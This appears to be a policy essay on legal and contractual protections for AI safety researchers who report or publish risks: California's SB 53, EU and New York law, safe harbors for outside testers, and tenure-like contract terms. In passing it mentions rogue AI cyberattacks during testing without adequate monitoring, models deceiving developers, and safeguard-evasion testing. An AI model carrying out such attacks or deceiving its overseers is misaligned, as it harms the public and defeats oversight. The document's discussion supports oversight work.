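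Under SB 53, a covered employee may make a protected report to the attorney general, "a federal authority," a person with authority over the employee, or another covered employee who has the authority to investigate or correct the problem. A frontier developer may not use a contract, including an ordinary confidentiality agreement, to prevent such a report.

The list does not include scientific journals, newspapers or outside evaluators such as METR. The Institute for Law & AI notes that the law doesn't explicitly protect public disclosure even when the danger is imminent. The Right to Warn signatories asked for that protection in 2024, at least for people who had tried other routes first. If a researcher reports a dangerous test result to the attorney general and later posts it online, the company can still punish the researcher for the post, though not for the report.

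Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang would have had the same difficulty if they had relied on SB 53 after OpenAI fired them. Whatever Korbak told METR, the law does not name METR as a recipient. It does name a "federal authority," but the institute thinks a court might not count a member of Congress as one. This matters to anyone at OpenAI who might have wanted to help the House Democrats asking about the dismissals.

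SB 53 gives evaluators no protection of their own. METR's staff worked inside Anthropic but were not its employees. If one of them reported a danger to the attorney general and Anthropic ended METR's access in response, that person would have no claim under these provisions.

A report to a manager is protected, though, which may help a researcher in a dispute over a paper. If the paper describes a catastrophic risk, the researcher can tell the manager so and argue for publication, and the employer cannot lawfully punish the researcher for raising the danger. The manager can still refuse to publish the paper.

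### The anonymous internal channel

SB 53 requires a large frontier developer to give covered employees a way to report dangers and violations anonymously inside the company. The developer must update the person who made the report every month on its investigation and what it has done. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except anyone the report accuses. Under SB 53, OpenAI's Compliance team could still close a matter because the proper people have already decided it, but the company would have to show the directors what the employee said and how Compliance answered.

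A company can probably work out who wrote many of these reports. If six people ran a test, a report that describes its results narrows the search to those six. The institute points out that SB 53 doesn't explicitly forbid a company from looking for the author. It also found that an employee may use the channel in "good faith" but can sue over retaliation only with "reasonable cause" for their belief. Someone who sincerely reports a weakly supported fear has therefore used the channel correctly, but may have no claim under SB 53 if the company identifies and fires them.

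### What happens after retaliation

A fired employee who sues must first prove by a preponderance of the evidence (more likely than not) that a protected report was a contributing factor in the firing. The report need not have been the main reason. The company must then prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have fired the employee anyway for legitimate, independent reasons.

The AAUP asks universities to meet the same higher standard when they dismiss a tenured professor. But a university has to prove its case at a hearing before the dismissal, while an AI company can fire the researcher first. The researcher then needs a lawyer and enough evidence to connect the firing to the report. That evidence may be hard to get if the company gave no written reasons, and Korbak says OpenAI gave none.

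The court can order the company to pay the legal fees of an employee who wins. It can also issue a temporary order against the retaliation, and must consider the chilling effect on other covered employees when deciding whether to issue one. An appeal doesn't suspend the order. A temporary order may be the most valuable remedy for a safety researcher, since damages paid three years later would not restore access to models that the company had since replaced.

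According to the institute, California can fine an employer up to $10,000 for each violation of its whistleblower protections, which is 0.002 percent of the $500 million revenue threshold for a large developer. The penalty for a large developer that publishes a misleading statement about its risks can reach $1 million. A lawsuit by a well-paid engineer would deter a company more than the whistleblower fine.

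SB 53 does not specifically address threats to take back vested equity, which OpenAI's exit agreements contained until 2024. A company that canceled a covered employee's shares because of a report to the attorney general would presumably be retaliating. However, SB 53 wouldn't stop a company from asking a departing researcher to promise never to criticize it in the press, because the law doesn't protect disclosures to the press.

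### Has anyone used it?

Nobody is publicly known to have used SB 53's whistleblower provisions since they took effect, but this is weak evidence that nobody has. The law exempts staff reports from public-records requests, and the attorney general's first yearly summary of them is not due until 2027. The summary will contain only anonymized totals and similar information.

On November 15, 2026, California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI. His office's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) alleges that the company knowingly developed and tested advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring, and misled the public. OpenAI employees could have helped Bonta's office prepare the case without anyone outside learning of it.

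The Hugging Face breach showed how high SB 53's reporting thresholds are. The law lists cyberattacks without human oversight, but the state said the breach did not meet the threshold for mandatory reporting (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). Under the law, a company generally has to report an incident only if it caused death, injury or catastrophic damage, or if a model deceived its developer in a way that made a catastrophe more likely.

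An employee who had foreseen the breach might have had a stronger claim to protection by citing OpenAI's own safety framework. If the framework had promised to monitor models during tests, the two employees who reportedly warned executives about poor monitoring would have been reporting a violation and would not have had to show that fifty people were in danger.

OpenAI had opposed SB 53. After the breach, it asked California to strengthen the law (Constantin, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, August 2026).

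### Why the protection is narrow

Earlier proposals would have protected more people than SB 53 does. State Senator Scott Wiener's previous AI bill, SB 1047, would have covered nearly everyone who worked on AI development, including contractors and advisers, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. An expert panel that Newsom convened then recommended protecting contractors and third parties as well as employees. Early drafts of SB 53 covered contractors, directors and officers, but amendments in the first week of September 2025 removed them and narrowed the range of dangers that people could report. An analysis for the California Assembly listed both the removal of contractors and a cut in the maximum civil penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

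Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, a group that cosponsored the bill, told San Francisco Public Press that companies had said they were worried insiders could do harm by revealing proprietary information. Gandhi said that if too many people had protection, more of them might use it unfairly against the companies. The sponsors wanted to protect the public but took the companies' concern about trade secrets seriously.

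The objection has some force. A short description of a new model's design can help a rival, and a leaked experiment on how a model helps people make a pathogen could help someone make one. An employee who expects to be fired for poor work might also file a report to make the firing harder to defend. If the employee could link the firing to the report, the company would then need clear and convincing evidence of the poor work.

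But trade secrets are a better reason to limit who may receive a report than who may make one. A contractor can warn the attorney general about a dangerous model without revealing any more than an employee would. Before passing a report to other parts of government, the attorney general must "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets and security. Companies in the aviation, motor vehicle and railroad industries have secrets too, yet San Francisco Public Press found that federal laws protect contractors who report safety hazards in those industries.

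### New York and the European Union

New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, also regulates the developers of the most capable models. It adds no whistleblower protections, so staff rely on the state's existing labor law, which is in some ways more generous than SB 53. The labor law protects people who reasonably believe that an employer's conduct poses "a substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety." According to the Institute for Law & AI, significant harm to even one person can be enough, and the law covers contractors. Like SB 53, however, it protects only reports to a supervisor or a public body, so it doesn't help a researcher who goes to a journal. It also does little for staff in San Francisco, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters.

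The European Union's 2019 whistleblower directive comes closer to protecting publication. Since August 2026, the EU's AI Act has applied the directive to people who report breaches of the Act. The directive covers contractors, former staff and directors, as well as relatives who could suffer retaliation at work. The institute thinks protecting relatives would matter in the San Francisco area, where both members of a couple often work in AI.

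Under the directive, people may make a breach public if they have reported it to the authorities and seen no appropriate action within three months, or six in some cases. They may go public immediately if they have reasonable grounds to believe that the danger to the public is imminent. This is why OpenAI's whistleblowing policy has an appendix on EU law. A researcher in Dublin might therefore be able to publish a test result lawfully when a colleague in San Francisco could not. But the result would have to reveal a breach of the law, so the directive wouldn't protect a paper that was merely embarrassing. The directive doesn't apply in Britain, where Google DeepMind has its headquarters, but Britain has its own whistleblower law.

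### Proposals and promises in Washington

No federal law specifically protects private-sector employees who warn about AI. Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 with sponsors from both parties. It would protect employees and contractors who report a substantial and specific danger from AI, even if the company has broken no law. *Where Whistleblower Protections Fit*, a January 2026 guide from the California legal publisher CEB, described federal AI proposals as stalled, and Grassley's bill has apparently not passed since.

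Federal officials have also tried to override state AI laws. In November 2025 members of Congress considered adding a provision to the annual defense bill that would do so. Bonta joined 36 state attorneys general from both parties in opposing it, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta, Bipartisan Coalition Urge Congress to Stand Up* (2025). On December 11, President Donald Trump signed an executive order that told the US attorney general to sue states over their AI regulations and threatened to withhold money for high-speed internet. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, and California was still applying SB 53 in September 2026, when it considered whether the Hugging Face breach was reportable. But Congress could still remove the protection by passing a law that preempts SB 53.

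On September 29, 2026, Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026), it calls for four layers of control at companies that build the most advanced models. A company should monitor its models, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and report the results to an independent committee of its board. Trump called the accord "morally binding," but it creates no legal requirements.

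Basu (2026) writes in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Dario Amodei signed for Anthropic but told reporters it was only "a start." David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

OpenAI fired Korbak, Balesni and Wang the same week. In *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (2026), Koch and two coauthors used the dismissals to argue that a moral promise gives no protection. They wrote that OpenAI had promised to share information with evaluators, then reportedly fired people for allegedly doing so. According to NPR, OpenAI said the three had mishandled sensitive information. Koch and his coauthors also argued that a company that polices itself will disclose only what it wants to. They complained that OpenAI had disclosed the Hugging Face breach only after Hugging Face announced it, and had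 kept another incident quiet for weeks until outside investigators found it.

That is too sweeping, because METR has published harsh criticism of both OpenAI and Anthropic after the companies voluntarily let it in. But the critics are right about the staff, because none of the four layers Mascellino describes protects an employee who answers the auditor's questions, and no court can enforce a moral obligation on the employee's behalf. SB 53 might occasionally help. If a company falsely told the public that an independent auditor had checked its controls, an employee could report the statement as misleading.

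### Safe harbors for outside researchers

Many people test AI models without working for the developer or having an agreement with it. They can publish without the developer's permission, but it can close their accounts or sue them. Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers*, reported that the leading companies' terms of service prohibited much safety research. A university researcher who tried to make a chatbot explain how to build a weapon, to show that its safeguards failed, could lose access to the chatbot halfway through the study. The researcher might also face a claim under federal laws against hacking or bypassing digital locks on copyrighted work.

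A safe harbor is a rule that protects people from such penalties if they follow set conditions. Software companies have long offered safe harbors to people who look for security flaws in good faith. In March 2024, more than 350 AI researchers and advocates signed a letter asking for the same protection for AI testing. Klyman and colleagues wanted Congress to add a safe harbor to a pending bill on access to social media data. They also proposed expanding a Defense Department program that pays people for finding security holes in AI models to cover finding unsafe behavior. Several companies had told them they would not change their rules until the government required it.

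The US Justice Department's computer crime section supported one part of this, an exemption from the copyright rules on digital locks. The Library of Congress, which grants such exemptions, did not adopt it in October 2024. Klyman and colleagues thought an exemption would not be enough, because researchers could still face claims under hacking laws.

They answered the objection that more testing would create more danger, saying that foreign adversaries would find the flaws anyway. This is probably true of many flaws, but a published method for defeating a safeguard can still help a criminal who would not have found it alone. A safe harbor could require researchers to tell the company first and give it time to fix the problem, as software security researchers often do. The company would then need a deadline, or it could delay a paper indefinitely by saying it was still working on a fix.

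A safe harbor would be especially useful to professors. It would let them test a company's model without fear of legal action, and tenure would protect their jobs when they published the results. But they could test only what the company had released, and would have no right to see its unreleased models or internal records.

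## Which university protections could work inside an AI company

An AI company could legally give its researchers some of the security that tenure gives professors. American professors once had no more protection than company researchers have now. In *Academic Freedom and Legal Scholarship*, a speech to law professors, Post (2015) recalled that faculty in Edward Ross's day were employees "serving at the will of their employers." Their position improved when universities adopted new rules.

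### Why the public might want it

Matthew Finkin, the law professor who answered McConnell's defense of religious limits, wrote *For the Common Good* (2009) with Robert Post. According to a review by Tanenhaus (2010), they think academic freedom belongs to the profession as a whole, though many professors mistake it for an individual right like free speech. Post gives the example of a newspaper writer who claims that the moon is made of green cheese. The government can't punish the writer, but an astronomy department can deny tenure to a young scholar who believes the same thing.

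Scholars judge one another's work, without interference from trustees, because the public needs the knowledge they produce. Post observes that nobody can learn whether cigarettes cause cancer by inhaling one, so people rely on disciplines that can find out. Similarly, a chatbot's users can't tell from ordinary use whether its safeguards would stop a determined terrorist, and they could be among the victims if the safeguards failed. The company has the test results, but it also has a financial reason to prefer some results to others.

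Other employees may ask why researchers should get special treatment. Fish's *Versions of Academic Freedom* quotes the legal scholar Frederick Schauer asking whether academics should have rights "not possessed by others." In *An Authoritative Word on Academic Freedom*, a column on Finkin and Post's book, Fish agrees with them that people support the production of knowledge and not "those who labor within it." On this view, the public's loss when a manager suppresses safety research is enough to justify protecting it, even if the researcher deserves no more liberty than an engineer does.

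A safety mission also makes the researcher's case easier to argue than Charles Curran's. Bean and Wilson give a religious university final authority over theology because it could not otherwise fulfill its purpose. A company that exists to make AI safe needs to know when a safeguard is failing, so a researcher who reports the failure serves that mission. This is a reason to tell executives, but they can accept it and still want to keep the report inside the company. The reason to publish the report is that people outside the company bear the risk.

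### A company is not a university

The founders of the AAUP argued that universities held a public trust because they asked the public for support. AI companies raise most of their money from investors who expect a return. In a 1930 passage that Fish quotes, Arthur Lovejoy conceded that academic freedom might seem peculiar because the teacher is "a salaried employee" who denies the employer's right to control the content of the work. Post replies that a university is no "ordinary business venture," but that argument gives little support to researchers who work for a business.

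The leading AI companies claim a public purpose, but that does not oblige them to publish, and they owe nobody a paper on how to train models more cheaply. The objection therefore defeats a general claim to academic freedom for all their employees. It is much less convincing for research that a company offers as evidence that its products are safe. If the company publishes the tests that went well and withholds the others, it is doing what the 1915 committee would have called sailing under false colors, and legislators who rely on the published tests get selective evidence that falls short of science.

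A company also has a weaker claim than a church to insist that its staff agree with it. Bean and Wilson quote the legal scholar James Nelson, who notes that the Boy Scouts can invoke the First Amendment to resist antidiscrimination laws but Walmart can't. If a state forbade AI companies to fire people over safety papers, they would probably have a harder time challenging the law than Brigham Young University would have challenging a similar one.

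A more practical difficulty is that publishing a finding can reveal trade secrets or help attackers. A company can often remove the sensitive details and publish the rest, since a failure rate usually reveals neither how a model works nor how to defeat its safeguards. But a paper explaining why a new design makes a model's reasoning harder to monitor has to describe the design. In that case, a contract could at most guarantee that a qualified outsider sees the full paper in private.

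### Who would judge the work

Post holds that only people in a discipline capable of advancing knowledge can claim academic freedom. Law is a hard case for this rule. The economist Thorstein Veblen wrote in 1918 that a law school belonged in a university "no more than a school of fencing or dancing." Post admits that law schools do not train their scholars through doctoral programs and that legal scholars borrow many of their methods from economics, history and other fields. He still counts law as a discipline, partly because nobody else in a university studies legal institutions so comprehensively.

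AI safety researchers could make a similar argument. They borrow from machine learning, statistics and computer security, but few other people study whether models deceive their users. However, how well they can judge one another depends on the question. Any good statistician can check a failure rate, but, as Cotra noted, there is no settled method for estimating whether a model will escape human control. A panel reviewing such an estimate would mostly compare its own opinions with the author's, so a contract could reasonably protect measurements more than forecasts.

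The field is also small, and many of its members work for a few competing companies or know people who do. Tanenhaus quotes Finkin and Post's view that good peer review keeps a "sensible and wise equilibrium between innovation and stability." A panel of safety researchers might not keep that equilibrium when judging a researcher who concluded that AI was much less dangerous than most in the field believe.

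### What researchers give up to publish

Some scientists accept lower pay to take part in open science. Stern (2004), in *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?*, studied postdoctoral biologists with several job offers and compared the offers each person received.

Comparing different people's pay could mislead, because the best scientists may get both more money and more freedom. Suppose a strong candidate can earn $100,000 in a job that allows publication or $110,000 in one that doesn't, and a weaker candidate's only offer is $80,000 without publication. The job that allows publication pays more than the $95,000 average of the others, even though the strong candidate would lose $10,000 by taking it. Stern found that the more scientific jobs paid less only when he compared offers to the same person. The result held when he excluded university jobs. He studied biologists two decades ago, who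 may have had different priorities from AI researchers today.

If the pattern carries over, a company could use a right to publish to attract staff. According to Heterodox Academy, university administrators long treated tenure more as a perk for recruiting and keeping faculty than as a protection for academic freedom. Ahmed's *Scientists and Firm-level Appropriation Strategy in Artificial Intelligence Research* used 200 million job advertisements and 1.1 million publications to show that American firms published more AI papers when they were recruiting, mainly in the fields where demand for staff was high. A company that wants more engineers may therefore publish more engineering research without becoming more willing to publish a paper on its failed safeguards.

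Critics of special protection can point out that AI researchers are in demand and can quit, and publishing helps them do so. Miserocchi, Noray and Wu (2026), in *The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers*, compared researchers whose papers were accepted at a leading AI conference with similar researchers whose papers were rejected. A publication raised the chance of moving to a top technology firm within one to three years by 2 to 6 percentage points.

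Industry also pays very well. Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues (2026), in *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need*, linked publications to US Census Bureau employment records for 42,000 AI researchers. In 2001 the top 1 percent earned $595,000 in industry and $301,000 in universities. By 2021 the figures were $1.94 million and $392,000, all in 2015 dollars. Researchers who moved permanently from universities to industry earned 63 percent more than similar people who changed jobs within academia. They also wrote 65 percent fewer papers a year and obtained far more patents.

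Papers may have fallen because the people who leave would rather build products, so the fall doesn't show that companies suppressed anything. But the figures weaken the argument that quitting is enough protection. A well-known researcher who leaves over a blocked paper will probably find another job, but the data stay with the old employer and the confidentiality agreement still applies. The next AI company is likely to have a publication review too. High pay protects researchers from poverty, but top earners who moved to a university for more freedom would give up around four-fifths of it.

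### What sponsors do to results

Medicine has better evidence than AI on how a company's interests affect research. Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017) combined 75 papers comparing drug and device studies sponsored by the manufacturer with studies funded in other ways. The sponsored studies were 27% more likely to find that the product worked and 34% more likely to reach a favorable overall conclusion. Their conclusions also matched their results less often. The reviewers had only four papers on harmful side effects and could not tell whether sponsorship made a difference there.

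On the standard measures, the sponsored studies didn't use worse methods, and they more often did a satisfactory job of keeping participants or researchers from knowing who received which treatment. The bias must come from something the standard checks miss, perhaps the choice of what to compare a drug with or how authors describe the outcome. Some of the gap could also have a cause other than bias, if companies pay for trials mainly when they already have reason to expect success. An AI company that asked peers to check only the methods of its papers could miss the same kind of bias.

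No comparable review exists for AI safety, but *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) examined what companies publish. Strauss and colleagues collected 9,439 papers on generative AI from five companies and six American universities, from January 2020 to March 2025. They classed 1,178 of these as safety and reliability research, with the help of a language model. Only 4 percent of the corporate papers covered high-stakes matters such as persuasion, misinformation, medical use or legal liability. The companies increasingly studied how to train and test models before release, and largely left research on bias to the universities. Strauss and colleagues argue that those best placed to see the risks of products in use have "economic and reputational incentives to underplay them."

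That may be right, but the universities' figure for high-stakes topics was only 6 percent, even though professors have no products to protect. Lack of data probably explains part of this, since only the companies can see how customers use their models. By the paper's raw counts, safety made up about 18 percent of the companies' generative AI papers and 13 percent of the universities'. Like Jeff Dean's count of Google's papers, these figures leave out any papers that reviewers blocked.

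### Andrew Ng's questions

After Timnit Gebru's departure from Google, Andrew Ng wrote a public letter, *Rules for Corporate AI Researchers*, that consists mostly of questions. He asked whether researchers should be free to release anything that isn't confidential, or whether companies should have the final say, which he called the de facto policy at many of them. He also asked who is to blame for a flawed paper, who should control patents, and how a company can apply its review fairly and consistently. Ng had submitted papers for review and set the policies for reviewing other people's, and he had withdrawn papers of his own that he thought weren't good enough.

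His one firm answer was that companies and researchers should set clear expectations in advance and keep to them, so that nobody spends months on a paper only to learn that it can't be published. He hoped the AI community would agree on rules and so nudge companies toward a balance.

Gebru would not have been surprised under Ng's rule, but a company could follow that rule and still block every paper that embarrasses it, as long as it announced the policy in advance. The 1940 limitations clause has the same weakness.

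### Tenure taken apart

No leading AI company is known to offer its researchers tenure, and nobody seems to have published a detailed plan for doing so. It would be hard to persuade a company whose technology changes every few months to offer lifetime appointments. But the AAUP recommends that a university hold the same hearing before dismissing an untenured professor in the middle of a fixed term as it would before dismissing a tenured one. A company could therefore offer a five-year contract that it can end early only for cause, and include whichever of the following protections it would accept.

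**Written limits** are the easiest protection to copy. The AAUP wants universities to put the terms of every appointment in writing, along with any later change. A company could list what a paper may not contain, such as working methods of attack, unreleased designs and customers' personal data. The list should not include anything as broad as "harm to the mission," which at Brigham Young could cover almost any finding. The company should also publish the list, because people who read its research need to know what it would have removed. Bean and Wilson make a similar point about universities. They think the AAUP has worried too much about warning professors and too little about warning students, who also need to know what kind of university they are joining.

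**Written reasons.** Under the AAUP's rules, even academic staff with no other protection should receive a statement of reasons and a chance to answer it before dismissal. A company could adopt this rule without the rest of tenure, and could also apply it when it blocks a paper. Its lawyers would probably object that a written reason could be used as evidence in a lawsuit. Secrecy is a weak reason for withholding an explanation from an employee who already knows the confidential information, as Mikita Balesni pointed out about OpenAI.

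**The burden of proof.** The law professor William Van Alstyne, quoted by Brown and Kurland, wrote that tenure gives a professor "a rebuttable presumption of professional excellence." The university needs evidence to overcome that presumption. An AI company has good reason to cut off a suspected spy's access to its servers immediately, but it could keep paying the person's salary while a committee deliberates, much as universities may suspend a professor who threatens immediate harm. Leaks are hard to prove, especially when people use disappearing messages, so a company might reasonably ask to prove a leak on the balance of probabilities and accept the stricter "clear and convincing" standard when it accuses someone of bad research.

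**A hearing before peers.** The AAUP's procedure suits secret material because the committee can meet in private. Members with a bias or an interest in the case must step aside, and each side can reject two members without giving a reason. I expect the hardest part would be finding independent peers. A company's researchers own its shares and, unlike the tenured professors who can sit on a university's committee, can lose their jobs for annoying the chief executive. The contract would have to protect panel members from retaliation for their votes, and at least one member should come from outside the company under a confidentiality agreement.

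**An outside appeal.** A company could go further here than most universities, where the governing board has the last word. One possible judge is Paul Christiano, a prominent AI safety researcher who joined OpenAI's board in 2026. The OpenAI Foundation called him "an independent voice on whether the industry's safeguards are adequate," but the foundation owns a large stake in the company. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no such stake, is better placed to hear an appeal. An arbitrator, like those many union contracts provide, would be more independent still. But an arbitrator might side with secrecy, as Toronto's hospitals feared, so the contract should let an arbitrator restore a job or release a paper but never extend a publication delay.

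A company could get around all five protections by keeping a researcher on the payroll but taking away the computing power the work requires. The AAUP anticipated similar tactics and recommends a full hearing before any severe penalty, such as a suspension. A company could also wait for the five years to run out. Under the AAUP's rules, a professor who says a nonrenewal violated academic freedom must first produce some evidence, and those who made the decision must then answer with evidence of their own. This protection is weaker than tenure but stronger than what an at-will employee has.

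### One finding under four sets of rules

In an invented example, a company tells the public that a safeguard on its chatbot blocks at least 99 percent of disguised requests for help with making a dangerous pathogen. A researcher named Lena sends it 500 such requests, and 40 get through, a failure rate of 8 percent. The true rate for requests like hers is probably between 6 and 11 percent. If each attempt is independent, someone who tries ten times has a 57 percent chance of getting through at least once. Lena's draft gives the rate and describes the kinds of request that worked. The chatbot is on sale, and a repair will take two months.

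Suppose first that Lena is a tenured professor. She runs her tests on the public version, and the company may close her account before she finishes. If it doesn't, she warns the company, gives it two months to fix the problem, and publishes. Other scientists may criticize her choice of requests, but her university can't dismiss her without proving something like fabrication at a hearing. The public learns about the 8 percent, though Lena never finds out whether the company already knew or whether its next model is worse.

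Now suppose Lena works for the company under a contract that forbids publications that "seriously harm the mission of safe AI." Her manager believes the paper would attract criminals and send customers to a more careless rival. Lena thinks the mission requires her to correct a false claim. The contract lets the executives decide what harms the mission, and they agree with the manager, perhaps sincerely. Lena had fair warning of the limit, but the warning doesn't help her publish. If the contract had instead banned publishing working methods of attack, she could have published the rate without describing the requests.

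Ordinary company review may stall Lena's paper without anyone refusing it. One reviewer wants 2,000 more tests, which is a sensible request. The security team wants to wait for the repair, and the communications staff want a gentler title. Seven months later, a new model has replaced the one she tested, and she either drops the paper or rewrites it as an account of how the safeguard improved. Daniel Kokotajlo told Fortune (2024) that OpenAI's communications and lobbying staff had a growing influence over what was appropriate to publish, and he described a "chilling effect" on research into the risks of artificial general intelligence. If Lena's manager fires her during the review for being difficult to work with, the company doesn't have to prove that she was. She could still report the false 99 percent claim to California's attorney general, if the state's law covers her company.

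If Lena's contract includes the full set of protections, the reviewers have 30 days to object in writing and may cite only limits on the published list. They object to the description of the requests, and Lena moves it to a confidential appendix. The company uses its one permitted delay, of 60 days, to repair the safeguard. Her manager also complains that 500 tests are too few. Because that is a question of quality, it goes to a panel of peers. The panel finds the sample adequate but tells her to state the margin of error and explain that ordinary users rarely send such requests. The paper appears on day 90, with the company's reply beside it.

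A month later the company accuses Lena of sending the confidential appendix to a friend at a rival. It cuts off her access, keeps paying her, and gives her the charge in writing. If it proves the charge to the panel, she loses her job but the paper stays published; otherwise she goes back to work. But the contract would not have protected her if her manager had assigned her to another project before she sent the first request.
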